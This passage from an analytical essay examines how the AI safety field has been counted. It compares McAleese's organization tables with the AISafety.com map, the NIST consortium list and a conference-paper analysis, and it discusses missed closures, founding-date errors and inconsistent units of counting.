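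It works better for counts of organizations, because assumptions about staff don't affect them. The first post's count for 2022 needed an 86% increase, which is within the reader's range. The same error in the 2025 count would mean there were about 123 technical organizations instead of 66. That is probably too high, since some of the 86% came from the rule change, and McAleese seems to have searched more thoroughly the second time.

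Still, the 2025 list is almost certainly missing some organizations. One commenter asked about Good Ancestors, Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations, three policy groups that McAleese had not found while searching. An earlier version of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gave 45 non-technical organizations in its text as well as its table, so McAleese apparently found the other four after publishing.

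### Closures

A web search in 2025 is good at finding groups that still exist but much worse at finding groups that have closed. This makes growth look faster than it was, because including the missing groups would raise the earlier counts but not the latest one.

The technical table shows signs of this problem. The three closures recorded in it are all organizations that McAleese had listed in 2022, and none of the 49 rows added since has a closure year. Encultured AI, which McAleese listed in 2022 with two researchers, is missing from the 2025 table without explanation. It may have closed, changed its work or not met the new rule.

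Including Encultured AI, 4 of the 21 organizations on the 2022 list had left the technical field by 2025. If the organizations that McAleese overlooked in 2022 left at the same rate, there would have been about 25 of them, of which 20 survived to be found later and around five are on neither list.

These corrections would lower the growth rate. Restoring Encultured AI and the Prague group raises the 2022 count from 39 to 41 and cuts growth over the next three years from 19% to 17% a year. Adding the five hypothetical groups as well would cut it to 13%. The 13% is only a rough illustration, because four departures are too few to give a reliable rate and one of them was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's move into advocacy.

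For example, neither of McAleese's tables includes Ought, so the backdated counts leave out its years as a research group. Ought began as a nonprofit doing alignment research. According to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, it spun off a company called Elicit in September 2023, selling its intellectual property and transferring most of its staff. Ought still exists and makes donations.

Organizations that stop working but stay on a list also exaggerate growth, because they inflate the latest count. The contractor who did the MATS search found many websites that people had started in a burst of enthusiasm and then abandoned. Compilers can also disagree about whether a group has closed. McAleese counts Sam Bowman's group at New York University as having closed in 2024, but in March 2026 the AISafety.com map still listed it as doing empirical research.

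### Founding dates

Errors in founding dates can make growth look faster or slower. A date that is too early raises the early counts and makes later growth look slower. Google DeepMind's date of 2010, for example, is the company's founding year. If its safety work began after 2015, the 2015 count would be four instead of five, and growth over the next ten years would be 32% a year instead of 29%. By contrast, McAleese dated Meta's superintelligence safety team to 2025, though the company is much older.

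Late dates have the opposite effect. McAleese counted the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague in 2022 but dated it to 2023 in the later table, which makes an existing group look new. The date for Bowman's group also changed from 2020 to 2022 between the posts.

Some organizations counted as new split off from existing ones. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, enters the table in 2023, but it grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which has had its own row since 2021. NIST lists METR as "formerly ARC Evals". The count rose by one when the team became independent, even though the team already existed.

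### Where the two main lists disagree

McAleese's tables and the AISafety.com map share many organizations, but each has many that the other lacks. Of the 106 organizations active in McAleese's tables in 2025, 79 were on the map in March 2026. The map had 38 of the 45 non-technical organizations and 46 of the 66 technical ones.

The seven missing non-technical organizations include the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and Encode AI. The map also lacks Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, though it lists Concordia's newsletter. Twelve of the 20 missing technical organizations are university groups, such as those of David Bau, Dawn Song and Sharon Li.

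McAleese's tables cover the map less well, particularly outside technical research.

| First-named category on the map | Listings | Also in McAleese's tables |
|---|---:|---:|
| Empirical research | 34 | 25 |
| Conceptual research | 23 | 13 |
| Governance | 31 | 18 |
| Strategy | 19 | 8 |
| Advocacy | 16 | 2 |

These raw listings include a few documents and people. For example, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the MIT group he runs have separate listings, but both match a single row in McAleese's data. The gap in advocacy is too wide for such details to explain, and only PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute appear in both sources. A little of the gap comes from timing, because the map is six months newer and at least one of the advocacy groups on it is described as new.

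The 13 missing governance organizations aren't all small. They include RAND's program on global and emerging risks, the Institute for Law & AI, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The MATS contractor found that ARI has 34 employees and probably spends more than $20 million a year. Its staff count would make it the third-largest entry in McAleese's non-technical table. The contractor hadn't heard of ARI before, and remarked on how little the field's social circles overlap.

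Merging the two lists gives about 250 organizations, or roughly 160 without the map's field-building categories. Both totals omit any group that neither compiler found and include some, such as xAI, that McAleese might reject.

### University and Chinese groups

An academic at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley told McAleese that the list missed safety work outside self-described safety organizations. The academic argued that some researchers work almost entirely on safety without using the label or belonging to a safety organization. The academic also linked to a Beijing institute with "AI safety" in its web address as an example of the Chinese groups missing from the list.

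The table may also undercount staff at the organizations it lists. The academic put the Berkeley center at about 18 technical FTEs, while McAleese's table has 10. McAleese agreed that the post counted people at AI safety organizations as a proxy for the field, and considered adding an "other" category for everyone else.

The researcher from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence made the opposite complaint, that McAleese had overcounted broad institutes, and expected the same problem at the Ada Lovelace Institute. The researcher also asked why the non-technical table included DeepMind but not every other leading AI company with a safety or governance team. McAleese replied that the staff figures were guesses at the fraction working on safety.

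Both complaints can be right. The Berkeley academic accepted that some staff at safety organizations do other work, but expected the undercount to be larger than the overcount. That seems likely for a count of organizations, because correcting the figures for broad institutes would mostly change their FTEs, while including the missing university and Chinese groups would add rows.

McAleese's technical table has only one group at a Chinese institution, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, but publication data suggests there should be more. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* used a machine-learning model to find safety-related articles in a very large research database. Tsinghua University produced the fifth-most articles, behind several American institutions led by Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. The Chinese Academy of Sciences was in the top ten for highly cited articles. Neither Chinese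 institution has an entry in McAleese's tables.

Much of this work would fail McAleese's rule because ETO used a deliberately broad definition, which produced about 45,000 articles for 2018–2023. But the data omits articles published only in Chinese. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reported that Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, and that the research groups are concentrated at universities. Compilers who look for organizations with "safety" in their names will easily miss these groups.

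### Conference papers

The best evidence on how much research happens outside the listed organizations comes from a 2026 analysis of three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The analysis used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by their titles and abstracts, and found 2,328 AI safety papers. The annual count rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, even though the 2026 figure doesn't include NeurIPS.

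They then searched the safety papers' author affiliations and acknowledgments for names from a list of known safety organizations, training programs and funders, and had a language model check each match. In 2019, 5 of the 9 papers were linked to at least one of these groups. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text (16%) were.

Papers linked to a dedicated organization increased from 5 to 150, while papers without such a link increased from 4 to 804. A count of these organizations would therefore miss most of the growth, even with accurate founding years.

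The 804 papers don't imply hundreds of missing organizations. One university department can produce dozens of papers, and an author may write on safety only once. The model also counts papers as safety research under a broader definition than McAleese's from 2022, and its makers concede that some papers may be only vaguely relevant to serious risks. They estimate that their search missed about 10% of affiliations, which would barely change the 16%. A larger problem is that many safety organizations publish reports, preprints and blog posts that never go to a conference, so their share of all safety research is probably higher.

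The results also depend heavily on the unit a compiler chooses, such as an institute or a single research group. Mila, a Montreal research institute, was the main organization behind 46 safety papers, second to MATS with 48 and ahead of Google DeepMind with 42. McAleese's tables omit Mila but include David Krueger's group, which has since moved there. The makers warn that their method was generous to Mila because it credited the institute for some papers its members had only co-written or mentored.

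### Wider definitions

A broader rule could add hundreds of organizations. *AI Civil Society Database*, by Bernholz and Blake, listed any organization whose stated aim was to build or study tools for AI that is "safe", "responsible", "trustworthy" or "ethical". They did most of the work at Stanford between July and November 2023, using news articles and the websites of organizations and funders. An organization that works on fairness in hiring software can qualify even if it has no interest in the risk of human extinction.

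Bernholz and Blake started with the hypothesis that there were hundreds of new organizations of this kind, with a small, closely connected group of people behind them. They also suspected that many were "hybrids", with different names and legal forms but the same founders, funders or employees. If so, a count of names would exaggerate the number of independent efforts. They share the spreadsheet by email, and its public page gives no total.

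NIST's February 2024 membership list for the US consortium has 225 entries, or 224 after removing a duplicate for Humane Intelligence. About 14 of the members are also in McAleese's tables, counting Google and Meta as matches for their safety teams. Adding the other 210 would nearly triple McAleese's combined count, from 106 to 316, but would include organizations whose main work isn't AI safety, such as John Deere, Pfizer and the New York Public Library.

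Even that list has no consistent unit of counting. Two institutes at the University of Oklahoma have separate entries, as do two at the University at Buffalo, but three Stanford centers share a single entry.

### The MATS census

The search done for MATS in spring 2026 should provide the best count, because it aimed to cover the whole field. As of early December 2026, MATS doesn't appear to have published the results, so there is no total to compare with the other lists.

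One difficulty described in the contractor's notes is that Nick Fitz appeared in a senior position at Lucid Computing, Seldon Labs, Andon Labs and Workshop Labs. Fitz has funded many safety organizations, and funders often take leadership or advisory roles in the groups they support. Adding up team pages would count Fitz four times and omit the contractor, who worked on the census for weeks but isn't listed on any team page.

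The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative helps a large funder administer its grants, handles research expenses for 26 groups and pays living stipends to some researchers, so the same dollar could also be counted twice, as spending by the initiative and by the group that receives it. Anyone counting organizations has to decide whether the initiative and the groups it supports are one entry or as many as 27, and some of those groups don't work on AI.
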